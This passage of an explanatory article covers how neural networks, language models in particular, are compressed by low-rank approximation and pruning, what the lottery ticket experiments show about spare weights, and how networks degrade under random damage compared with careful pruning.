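where the minimum is over all matrices W′ of rank k or less, and ‖W − W′‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The best approximation keeps the k largest singular values and drops the rest. In the example, every entry changes by 0.5, so the squared differences add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is the square of the singular value that was dropped.

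A matrix of low rank is also cheap to store. If W has m rows and n columns, a rank-r approximation is the product of one matrix with m rows and r columns and another with r rows and n columns. Together they hold r(m + n) numbers. Sundrani, Tudisco and Minervini (2025), in *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection*, give the size relative to the original as

r(m + n) / mn

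### One matrix cut in three ways

A matrix that connects 1,000 units to another 1,000 has a million weights. Suppose an engineer wants to keep only about 100,000 numbers.

Scattered pruning keeps 100 weights in each row, or 100,000 in total. Low-rank compression replaces the matrix with two thin ones, 1,000 by 50 and 50 by 1,000, which also hold 100,000 numbers. Structured pruning deletes 684 units on each side and leaves a 316 by 316 block, which holds 99,856. The three results are almost the same size but differ greatly in rank. The last column shows the ranks when the engineer keeps half the numbers instead of a tenth.

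| Method | What remains at a tenth of the size | Rank at a tenth | Rank at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pruning | 100 weights in each of 1,000 rows | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Structured pruning | a 316 by 316 block | at most 316 | at most 707 |
| Low-rank compression | two thin matrices of width 50 | 50 | 250 |

Low-rank compression of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix to half its size removes three-quarters of its directions, because each direction takes 2,000 numbers to store. At rank 500, the two thin matrices that replace the original are as large as it was, and above that they are larger.

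With 50 directions left, two inputs that differ only along the other 950 independent directions produce the same output. The matrix with weights removed at scattered positions still gives a different output for every different input, but those outputs are no longer correct.

Structured pruning lowers rank because deleting a unit removes a whole row from one matrix and a whole column from the next. A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of rows or columns, so a 316 by 316 block has a rank of at most 316. Each weight connects two units and is removed if either unit is deleted, so deleting 68% of the units in every layer deletes about 90% of the weights between them.

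*Towards Higher Ranks via Adversarial Weight Pruning* (2023) connects this to the information that a layer passes on. If X is a table of many inputs to the layer, then

rank(WX) ≤ min(rank(W), rank(X))

so the layer's output can't have more independent directions than its weight matrix. Language models are partly protected, because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. A direction that one matrix blocks can still travel around it.

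### Why scattered deletion usually leaves the rank intact

A square matrix has full rank when its determinant is not zero. The determinant is a sum of products, each containing exactly one weight from each row and each column. If at least one of these products contains no deleted weight, the matrix keeps full rank unless the surviving products cancel exactly, which almost never happens with trained weights.

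A square matrix with an empty row or column cannot have full rank, because every product in its determinant includes a zero. In a large random pattern, this is nearly the only way that removing weights reduces rank. Suppose each row of an n by n matrix keeps d weights in randomly chosen columns. A given column is empty with probability (1 − d/n)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵈ, so the expected number of empty columns is about n × e⁻ᵈ. That number falls below one once d exceeds ln(n), which is 6.9 for a matrix with 1,000 rows.

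With five weights in each row, about seven of the 1,000 columns would be empty. With ten, the expected number is 0.04, and with twenty it is about 0.000002. A random matrix of this size would usually have full rank even at 99% sparsity, which leaves ten weights per row.

Real pruning rules score weights by size or effect instead of choosing them at random, and the low-scoring weights often cluster in the same rows or columns. *Towards Higher Ranks via Adversarial Weight Pruning* reports that at high sparsity, scattered pruning partly turns into structured pruning, and proposes a method that keeps the rank of the weight matrices high.

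This could happen in the LLaMA-2-7B experiment described earlier, where pruning 90% of the model's weights left one matrix with only 0.1% of its weights. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in that model, 0.1% is about four weights per row. That is less than ln(4,096), which is about 8.3, so even a random pattern would leave about 68 rows and 68 columns empty.

### What rank leaves out

A layer can have full rank and still lose everything it learned. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has rank 1,000 with only 1,000 nonzero weights, but if it replaced a trained matrix, the layer would just copy its input. Rank also counts a singular value of 0.0001 the same as one of 100, so a full-rank matrix can still pass almost all of its signal through a few directions.

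A second useful measure is therefore how close the compressed matrix is to the original. Suppose the million weights are independent random draws from a bell curve. The largest tenth of the weights accounts for about 44% of the sum of the squared weights. The best rank-50 approximation captures only about 17%, and a 316 by 316 block captures little more than 10%. Scattered pruning does best here because it can keep the largest weights wherever they are. But if the original matrix had rank 50, low-rank compression would reproduce it perfectly, and scattered pruning would do much worse.

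Trained weight matrices are usually much closer to the random case. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (Bini, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the singular values of pretrained language models decline slowly, so there is no obvious point at which to cut them off. Sinha and Fleuret tested the plain Eckart–Young approximation on LLaMA-7B, the 2023 predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B. Reducing the matrices to 80% of their original stored numbers raised perplexity from 5.68 to about 20,000, which made the model useless.

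The plain approximation fails because it treats all input directions as equally common. In the small example above, it would be a perfect replacement if every input looked like (1, 1) and a complete failure if every input looked like (1, −1). A better method measures which directions the inputs actually use. With X as a table of inputs recorded from sample text, it looks for the rank-k matrix W′ that minimises

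‖WX − W′X‖²

This is the same layer-by-layer error that SparseGPT minimises when it prunes scattered weights. The solution is to find a matrix L with LLᵀ = XXᵀ, apply the Eckart–Young cut to WL instead of W, and multiply the result by L⁻¹. Multiplying by L scales each direction according to how strongly the inputs use it. If inputs like (1, −1) were ten times as large as inputs like (1, 1), the scores would be 1 × 10 for (1, −1) and 3 × 1 for (1, 1), so the method would keep (1, −1) despite its smaller singular value.

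With this change, LLaMA-7B at 80% of its original size had a perplexity of 7.89 instead of 20,000. Sinha and Fleuret then lowered the perplexity to 6.89 by training the thin matrices in each block of layers to match that block's original output. The same training lowered the perplexity of even the plain approximation to 7.35.

The method works because the signals passed between layers, called activations, tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than the weight matrices allow. A full-rank matrix has many directions that ordinary inputs hardly use, so removing those directions has little effect on performance.

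However, which directions seem unimportant depends on the sample text. Sinha and Fleuret compressed LLaMA-7B to 60% of its size using Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 8.35 on other Wikipedia text, but it roughly tripled, from 8.34 to 24.94, on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Some of the directions the model hardly used on Wikipedia text were apparently important for other writing.

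### Small singular values can matter

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) looked for learned structure in three language models: BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. A matrix of random weights has a predictable spread of singular values, so the paper treated departures from that spread as signs of learning. Some matrices stayed close to the random pattern, while others had singular values that were larger or smaller than it predicts. The directions with these unusual values, including some of the smallest, aligned with directions that were prominent in the models' activations.

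When Staats and colleagues removed groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia, performance fell most where the spread of the values departed from the random pattern. In Pythia, the smallest singular values became aligned with the activations only late in training. Removing the smallest values before fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, seemed to do little harm, but removing them afterwards significantly lowered performance. Staats and colleagues infer from the fine-tuning results that compressing a model after its safety training could damage that training.

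Bini and colleagues argue that the strength of the activations along a direction is also a poor guide to its importance, because the rest of the network may not use a strong signal or may depend on a weak one. Their method keeps the original weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn which directions to remove, so that the compressed model's predictions stay close to the original's.

Researchers compared learning which directions to remove from each matrix with choosing the same number by formula. With 70% of the weights removed from LLaMA-2-7B, the formula gave a perplexity of 222.8 and the learned choice gave 10.9. The learned choice generally kept fewer of the directions with large singular values and more of those with small ones.

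### Comparisons at equal size

*1+1>2* (Zong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared scattered pruning with low-rank compression on eight LLaMA and Qwen models. Each method kept half the weights, without retraining. Scattered pruning with Wanda raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 5.47 to 6.92. SVD-LLM, a low-rank method that takes activations into account, raised it to 27.82.

Low-rank compression did worst on every model. On LLaMA-3-8B it raised perplexity from 6.24 to 42.63, while Wanda raised it to 9.65. On the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-3, low-rank compression raised perplexity from 2.86 to 12.65, and Wanda raised it to 5.82.

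The gap in test accuracy was just as large. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 67.0% on six multiple-choice tests before compression, 64.1% after Wanda and 38.1% after SVD-LLM. Random guessing on these tests would score about 37.5%, so the low-rank model had lost nearly all the ability the tests measure.

Structured pruning also does much worse than scattered pruning at this size. Sinha and Fleuret collected results for four structured methods on five of the same six tests, where the full LLaMA-2-7B scores 65%. With half the weights removed, models pruned by these methods averaged between 42% and 47%, while guessing would score about 35%.

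The next table adds figures from Bini and colleagues, who tested SliceGPT, a structured method that rotates the activations and then deletes rows and columns. All figures are for LLaMA-2-7B with half of its weights removed. They come from two sets of experiments, but both tested SVD-LLM and got similar results (27.8 and 30.2).

| Method | Perplexity | Experiments by |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 5.47 | Zong and colleagues |
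| Scattered plus low-rank | 6.61 | Zong and colleagues |
| Scattered (Wanda) | 6.92 | Zong and colleagues |
| Low-rank, learned directions | 8.0 | Bini and colleagues |
| Structured (SliceGPT) | 25.2 | Bini and colleagues |
| Low-rank, directions chosen by formula (SVD-LLM) | 27.8 | Zong and colleagues |

Structured pruning and low-rank compression perform similarly in practice, even though structured pruning keeps more directions at the same size in the worked example. Low-rank compression can choose any directions, including combinations of many units, while structured pruning usually has to keep or delete whole units. SliceGPT's rotation partly removes this restriction.

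Whether low-rank or structured methods score higher also depends on the particular method. At 60% of full size, Sinha and Fleuret's low-rank method scored 52% on the five tests, the four structured methods scored between 48% and 53%, and SVD-LLM, another low-rank method, scored 40%. Sundrani and colleagues' method, which learns a separate rank for each matrix, consistently beat LLM-Pruner, a structured method, when neither compressed model was trained further.

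Training also changes the comparison with scattered pruning. With 70% of the weights removed from LLaMA-2-7B, the learned low-rank method reached a perplexity of 10.9, far better than Wanda's 77.08 and about the same as the 10.99 that Randrianantenaina and colleagues reached by gradual scattered pruning with retraining.

This result makes the low-rank model look somewhat better than it is, because Bini and colleagues chose its directions using about two million tokens from the same Wikipedia collection as the test. When they chose the directions using a set of instructions and answers instead, its average accuracy on six tests fell from 56.9% to 42.2%. The gradually pruned model lost 11 points on a different set of seven tests. Losing rank is therefore very damaging when a formula is used to choose what to remove, and much less so when training on the network's own output is used instead.

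Engineers still use structured and low-rank methods because computers handle scattered weights less efficiently. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains that scattered pruning generally preserves more accuracy for each weight deleted, but the computer must store the position of every surviving weight, and the calculations run less efficiently on modern chips.

Xia, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models*, stored one matrix as a low-rank part plus scattered weights in 5% of its positions. This version used less than half the memory of the original but ran about 37 times more slowly, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers.

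### Why combining the two methods helps

For some matrices, neither removing weights nor removing rank works well alone. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix could have 0.1 in every position, with 5 added to each diagonal entry. If every input is 1, each unit receives 1,000 × 0.1 + 5 = 105.

Scattered pruning at 90% sparsity keeps the diagonal weight and 99 of the small weights in each row, so each unit receives only 15. Each small weight matters little, but together they supply most of the total. Low-rank compression handles the small weights easily, because a matrix with the same number everywhere has rank 1. However, the diagonal adds 5 to each of the 1,000 directions, and a rank-50 matrix can keep only 50 of them.

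Two thin matrices of width 1 can store the constant part in 2,000 numbers, and a list of 1,000 scattered weights can store the diagonal. Together they reproduce the matrix exactly with 3,000 numbers, whereas each method alone used 100,000 and did not reproduce it exactly.

Trained matrices are not this tidy, but Kumar and Gupta (2025) describe a similar division in *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM*. The sparse part can exactly store the weights that are far larger than the rest, leaving a smoother matrix that is easier to approximate with a low-rank one.

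Zong and colleagues built their combined method by looking for a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S that together minimise

‖(W − L − S)X‖²

No practical method finds the best L and S directly, so their method alternates between them. It fits L to what remains of the original weights after subtracting S, then prunes what remains after subtracting L to get a new S, and repeats. Removing the low-rank part first also makes pruning easier, because the remainder has fewer extremely important weights and more that hardly matter.

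The low-rank part is small. Even at rank 128, the largest that Zong and colleagues used, it has only about 6% as many parameters as a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and the other parameters kept are scattered weights. The combination improved on scattered pruning in all eight models, but only modestly. For LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity was 6.61 instead of 6.92, and average accuracy was 65.2% instead of 64.1%. That reverses about a fifth of the rise in perplexity and two-fifths of the loss in accuracy caused by scattered pruning.

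A Qwen2.5 model reduced to half its size matched the original on the standard tests after some further training of its thin matrices. However, those tests are fairly easy and can miss damage that harder ones reveal.

The low-rank part can also be added after pruning as a repair. In the doctoral thesis *Compression Trinity*, Mozaffari (2026) pruned a model and stored its weights with fewer digits, then calculated a low-rank matrix to correct as much of the resulting error as possible. This improved accuracy by up to 5.66% over the best earlier methods. In another experiment, Mozaffari trained models with sparse weights and added low-rank matrices only for the last 1% of training, which was enough to recover accuracy lost to sparsity.

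Other combinations also help. In *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression*, Han, Hu and Shen (2026) combined low-rank compression, the deletion of channels (the separate values that pass between layers) and a system that skips some layers for each token. At the same total sparsity, this combination outperformed any single kind of compression, and it worked best when the cuts were split fairly evenly between permanent deletions and skipping. It delayed the sharp drop in performance but did not prevent it.

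### Scattered and clustered deletions

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of clustering more directly. They trained a language model with a billion weights, encouraging each matrix to become the sum of a low-rank part and a few scattered weights. They then compressed it several times, always to 500 million numbers, but changed the size of the square blocks in which the sparse part had to keep or delete weights.

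| Block size | Perplexity at 500 million | Perplexity at 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 14.11 | 13.78 |
| 2 by 2 | 17.29 | 14.19 |
| 4 by 4 | 87.44 | 18.28 |
| 8 by 8 | 456.52 | 43.58 |
| 16 by 16 | 1,497.68 | 98.83 |

Pruning in larger blocks deletes important weights that sit among unimportant ones and keeps unimportant weights that sit beside important ones. This clustering does more harm as fewer weights are kept. It is therefore risky to predict the effect of a concentrated loss from the share of scattered weights that a network can spare.

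The network in that experiment had learned with scattered weights and couldn't adjust to the blocks. Xia and colleagues also trained models of the same size with blocks in place from the start. With 16 by 16 blocks and 500 million numbers, perplexity was 17.03, compared with 17.86 for a model trained to use only low-rank matrices. Imposing blocks of that size after training had given a perplexity of nearly 1,500, but training with them raised perplexity by only about three points.

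## Why does a trained network have weights to spare?

Many networks are overparameterised once training ends. Networks that are small from the start often learn more slowly and end up less accurate than large ones pruned to the same size. The weights that a trained network can do without may therefore have helped it to learn.

### The lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether the small network that pruning leaves behind could have learned the task alone. Their procedure has five steps:

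1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights in each layer.
4. Rewind every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the small network that remains.

Rewinding erases everything the surviving weights learned, leaving the small network with only the pattern of surviving connections and their original values. Frankle and Carbin repeated the cycle, deleting about a fifth of the remaining weights each round, so about 15 rounds left under 4% of the network's weights.

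Frankle and Carbin's simplest example was a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. A pruned version with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network did. A version with 13.5% was also about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. Performance didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights, or roughly 9,600, were left. They called a small network that matched or beat the full one in this way a winning ticket.

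The control networks kept each pattern of connections but started from new random values. The more weights these networks had lost, the more slowly they learned. Their accuracy fell below the full network's when about 21% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9% remained. The weights in winning tickets also moved further during training than other weights did, so their original values were not simply close to their final values already.

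Frankle and Carbin suggested, but did not test, that gradient descent mostly trains a subset of weights that happened to start with good values, and that a large network contains more possible subsets. Suppose, for illustration, that a small network has a 1% chance of starting with values that let it learn well. A large network made of 500 such small networks, with no weights in common, has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one good one. After training, most of the others would be spare. Real subsets overlap, so the true odds are different. If the explanation is right, a trained network has spare weights because starting with many subsets made it more likely that at least one would start well.

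### Small networks trained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018). They built a network with the same shape as a pruned one, gave it new random weights, and trained it for about as much computation as the large network had received (somewhat less in some of the larger tests). It often did as well as the pruned network, or better.

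The table shows some of their accuracy figures. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet has a thousand categories.

| Network and images | What pruning removed | Full network | Pruned and retrained | Same shape, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 70% of channels | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of channels | 70.8% | 68.6% | 71.2% |
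| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 80% of weights, scattered | 95.0% | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 95% of weights, scattered | 95.0% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of weights, scattered | 76.2% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

When pruning removed whole channels, keeping the weights inherited from the large network worked no better than training the small network from scratch, and sometimes did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inherited weights can trap the small network in a poor solution. When pruning removed individual weights scattered through the network, training from scratch kept up on CIFAR-10 until sparsity became extreme, but fell short on ImageNet even at 60% sparsity.

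Some of the small networks trained "from scratch" also still depended on a large one. Where a pruning rule had chosen how many channels or which individual weights to keep, Liu and colleagues copied that choice, which required training the large network first. In VGG networks, randomly placed connections needed far more weights than the copied pattern to reach the same accuracy. In more modern designs, the copied pattern often made little difference.

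The two groups disagreed about whether the original starting values help. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of using them depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At the usual rate of 0.1, a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed reached 93.74% accuracy with the original values and 93.72% with new ones. At 0.01, accuracy was 92.75% with the original values and 92.07% with new ones, both lower than at the higher rate.

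Frankle and Carbin had seen the same sensitivity in their deeper networks. They replied that the original values matter once pruning goes far enough. They agreed that VGG-19 can lose 80% of its weights, restart from new random values and still match the full network. But when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, they found winning tickets with only 1.5% of the weights. Networks that small did much worse when they started from new random values.

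Part of the disagreement comes from how oversized the VGG networks are. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that VGG-16, which has 14.7 million weights, could lose about 83% of them at random and still train to full accuracy on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20, which has 274,000, could lose only 20%. Deleting 80% of the weights is therefore within VGG-16's limit but far beyond ResNet-20's.

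### Larger networks

The original recipe fails on harder tasks. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated both groups' experiments on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on an English-to-German translation network, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. They tried the original starting values, new random values, and new random values with twice as much training. None of these matched a network pruned gradually during training, and the gap widened as sparsity rose. Gradual pruning with 50% more training removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights and reduced its accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points.

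Frankle and colleagues then found a version that works on larger networks. When they reset a pruned ResNet-50's weights to their initial values and retrained it, its accuracy was 2.4 points below the full network's and barely above that of a randomly pruned one. When they instead reset the weights to their values after five passes through the training images, about 5.5% of the way into training, the pruned network matched the full one.

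They traced the difference to how stable the network's training was at that point. They made two copies of a network, trained both on the same images in different random orders, then blended their weights. If the blend works as well as the copies, both runs have ended in the same low-loss region. Blends of copies that split at the very start did no better than guessing, except in the smallest network. Copies that split a little later blended well. At extreme sparsity, pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they passed this test. This correlation doesn't prove that stability causes the success.

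Either way, the larger networks needed some training at full size before a small part could be trained alone. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a more stable training method to rewind large networks to the start, but their experiments suggest that winning tickets return to the region of solutions that the full network had already found. If so, the pattern of surviving connections carries information from the full-size training, and nobody could have found these tickets without that training.

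Later work supports each side under different conditions. Liu and colleagues are right that a small network can learn from scratch when pruning removes whole channels from an image network, or when it removes a light or moderate share of scattered weights from an oversized network. At high sparsity the starting values matter, as Frankle and Carbin claimed, although in larger networks those values must come from a little way into training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that winning tickets exist broadly but notes that they are hard to identify before training. Frankle no longer thinks people should work on them as a research area.

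Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), a 410-million-weight model pruned to 160 million and trained on another 10 billion tokens scored 43.5 on average, the same as a 160-million-weight model trained from scratch on 300 billion. With 33 billion extra tokens, the pruned model scored 45.8. Pruning saves training in this case only for someone who already has the larger model, which was itself trained on 300 billion tokens.

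*Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned models with models trained from scratch, giving both the same number of training tokens. The pruned models' advantage shrank as more was removed. At 81.3% pruning, models with narrowed layers still led by 5.1 points on average, but models with whole layers removed had no lead.

A large network pruned without retraining may do no better than one that was small from the start. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) cut Vicuna-13B to about seven billion weights, the size of Vicuna-7B. The best pruned version scored 46.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 46.7% for Vicuna-7B.

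### Why size still helps

If ResNet-50 can lose four-fifths of its weights at almost no cost, it may seem odd that developers keep building larger networks. They do so because performance improves steadily with size, and the regularities that describe this improvement are called scaling laws. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the usual form for a language model's loss:

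L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. One widely used estimate puts α at about 0.46 and β at about 0.51. A model with a tenth of the weights then has a size term 10^0.46, or about 2.9, times as large, and extra text cannot reduce that term. The formula may not hold for unlimited text, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so they also looked for the cause in experiments.

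They started with networks that learn many simple tasks at once. In their analysis, the value of learning a feature is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable.

For example, suppose one task makes up 90% of the training data and has three features with importances of 1, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each importance by the task's share of the data gives values of 0.9, 0.27 and 0.18. A second task makes up the other 10% and has one feature with an importance of 1, so its value is 0.1. A network with room for three features uses all that room for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, though it could easily have learned the rare task if trained on it alone.

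Training makes the competition worse. A small network learns a little from each batch of the rare task, but updates for common tasks overwrite it before the next such batch arrives. A larger network has enough room to learn the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak, and the network can keep what it learned about the rare task and build on it.

Huang and colleagues tested this in language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed invented tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering, into the training data at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Spacing the same number of examples further apart also made learning harder. In a 20-million-weight model, ordinary text often pushed the units that handled the comparison task in directions that interfered with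 it, while in a billion-weight model the interference was close to zero.

These results come from models that differ in size from the start, so applying them to pruning requires an inference, though a plausible one. Extra weights can protect rare skills while a network is learning them, and the trained network may then be able to store the same skills with fewer weights.

A small network may also be able to store a solution that it could not learn. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) proves that, under certain definitions of size, almost any network has a drastically smaller equivalent. The proof builds the small network from the large one, so it does not show that gradient descent could reach the small network from random starting weights.

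Pruning therefore measures how small a network can be and still hold what a larger one learned, but it gives little evidence about how small a network could have learned the same things. Outside the easier cases that Liu and colleagues identified, it is usually a mistake to conclude from pruning 80% of a network that one a fifth the size would have learned equally well. It is easy to make the same mistake about a child who loses brain tissue in infancy, before most learning has taken place.

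### Few connections during learning

OpenAI researchers have trained language models with most connections missing for much of the training, to make the models easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes models trained on Python code in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The models start dense and become sparser during training, and a weight at zero can still return if later updates make it large enough.

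Gao and colleagues varied the total size of the model and the number of nonzero weights separately. With the total size fixed, making a model sparser worsened its predictions but simplified its inner workings. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model wider improved its predictions and also simplified its inner workings. Wider matrices have more positions for the same number of connections, so training can produce more arrangements of them. This fits the idea behind the lottery ticket hypothesis, that part of what a network learns is which connections to use.

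These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Some of that computation is wasted, for example on units that stop responding to anything during training, and better methods might remove this waste. But Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered connections will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

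Making the network larger thus restored some of the lost capability, but it also used some of the computation that a small network was meant to save. The brain's wiring is already very sparse, so the more relevant lesson for it may be that a sparse network can still use nearly all of its connections. A trained network with only one weight in a thousand left may not be able to lose many more.

### Skills share units

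Skills were also more separate in the sparse models. Gao and colleagues looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, by deleting units and other components until only the smallest set that could still do the task remained. In the sparse models these sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in dense models with the same overall loss, so even a simple skill in a dense network is spread over many weights.

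*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies how this spreading affects pruning, using an artificial task built from strings of 0s and 1s. In each simple version, the network must determine whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of 1s. A harder version combines four simple ones, so the answer depends on 16 positions.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on the hard version, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the hard version and the four simple ones together, 27 learned it. The simple versions probably supplied intermediate steps that the networks could combine. A network that ends up doing one narrow job may therefore have needed much broader training to learn it. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that many narrow skills don't need this broader training.

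Next they trained networks on two families of these tasks and tried to delete the ability to do one while keeping the other. They scored each unit by how much the loss on the wanted family changed without it, and removed the lowest-scoring units first. Performance on the wanted family soon fell, because its workings were spread across many units. A thousand steps of retraining restored it even with more units removed, but often performance on the unwanted family could partly recover too. The two families were much more entangled with some random starting values than with others.

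Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero separated the skills much more cleanly, allowed heavier pruning and removed the unwanted skill more reliably. So different units can hold different skills, but ordinary training does little to arrange them that way. A network may have many spare weights and still have no group of units that can be removed without harming several skills.

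### Does longer training use up the surplus?

If spare weights are capacity that training has not used, a network of the same design trained on more data should have fewer of them. *Understanding Artificial Neural Network's Behavior from Neuron Activation Perspective* (2024) derives this prediction from a mathematical model, which also predicts that a larger network trained on the same data should be more compressible.

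The most direct evidence that more training leaves fewer weights to spare comes from Meta's models. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as Llama-2-7B, a model of similar size. *GPTailor* (2025), which prunes models by removing and recombining layers, kept 92.2% of Llama-2-7B's performance but a smaller share of Llama-3-8B's. Zong and colleagues also found that removing half the weights raised perplexity by a larger proportion in Llama-3-8B than in Llama-2-7B. But the two models also differ in vocabulary and design, so the amount of training may not be the cause.

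More systematic evidence comes from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits instead of deleting it. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that, at every model size tested, quantization does more damage as training data grows, and that it does less damage to larger models trained on the same data. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern and offers a reason. Early in training the weights fluctuate widely, so the model has to tolerate small changes to them. Later they settle into a narrow range, and rounding can push them outside it.

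*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) disputes the role of data. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training. In the openly available models it examined, damage from quantization rose abruptly as the learning rate fell, regardless of how much data the model had trained on. On this view, the earlier experiments mostly detected the effect of the learning rate. These results also don't establish that deleting weights has the same effect as rounding them.

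The prediction about size has more direct support. In *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), the average performance of LLaMA-13B and OPT-30B stayed flat until pruning had removed 50–60% of the weights. On question answering, however, almost every model collapsed beyond 40–50%, and OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B fell to nearly random answers soon after 20%. Small size may explain both failures, but according to *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Meta made LLaMA-3.2-3B by pruning a larger model, so some of its spare weights may already have been removed.

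## What happens when an artificial network is damaged instead of pruned?

Engineers choose which parts of a network to prune, so a stroke or a blow to the head is more like experiments that delete random parts or whole pieces of a trained network and then measure what still works. Networks can lose a fair amount this way and still work, but much less than they can lose through careful pruning, and losing a few particular weights can ruin a very large network.

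### Random damage

Raghavan and colleagues deleted units at random from two image classifiers. The first classified handwritten digits and had a single layer of 400 units between its input and its output. It lost only about 10% of its performance when 80% of those units were deleted. The second, VGG-11, classified CIFAR-10 photographs and tolerated the loss of about 60% of the units in any layer. Beyond these levels of damage, the accuracy of both networks collapsed. Both had easy tasks and far more units than those tasks needed.

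Deleting weights at random does more harm to a network with a harder task. In *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016) imitated injured nerve fibres by setting randomly chosen weights to zero in three image networks, without retraining them. On curves fitted to their results, accuracy fell halfway to the level of guessing after the loss of about 39% of the weights in a network that reads digits, 58% in one that matches faces, and 15% in one that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The last network is as large as AlexNet and does the same task, yet Han and colleagues could delete about half of AlexNet's weights, smallest first and also without retraining, before accuracy fell.

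The digit reader gives the most direct comparison between selective pruning and random damage. Deleting the smallest 69.4% of its weights lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.5%. At the same level of random damage, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 17%, compared with 10% for guessing. Deleting the largest weights first lowered accuracy even more than random damage did.

Results also varied a good deal between trials with the same amount of damage, depending on which weights were lost. Lusch and colleagues speculate that something similar may explain why two soldiers near the same explosion can have very different injuries. Many of the early mistakes were understandable. At 12% damage the object classifier stopped recognising a green pepper, and its wrong answers included a Granny Smith apple and a tennis ball. It mislabelled a harder photograph of mixed vegetables at 4% damage.

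Raghavan and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the choice matters so much. Any small change to a network's weights is a combination of independent directions, each of which is a particular pattern of changes across all the weights. If cᵢ is the size of the change along direction i, then

change in output = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ

where λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. In the networks they tested, fewer than one direction in a thousand had a sensitivity worth worrying about. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions, one with a sensitivity of 10 and the rest with none. A change of size 1 spread evenly over all of them gives each cᵢ² a value of 1/1,000, so the output changes by 0.01. The same change aimed entirely at the sensitive direction alters the output by 10.

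Random changes of a fixed small size left VGG-11's accuracy between 88% and 91%, close to its original 91%. A change of the same size in a chosen direction cut it to 13%, and the network labelled most of the photographs as cars. A digit-recognition network with two hidden layers stayed above 97% after random changes but fell from 98% to 70% after an aimed one. Injuries aren't aimed, so a small one will usually miss the sensitive directions, but one that destroys a large share of a network is much more likely to hit some of them.

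### Single weights and units

Deleting a single weight can raise some language models' perplexity a thousandfold and leave them unable to write meaningful text (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Llama-7B has one such weight in an early layer, according to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the research. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, made the model only slightly worse.

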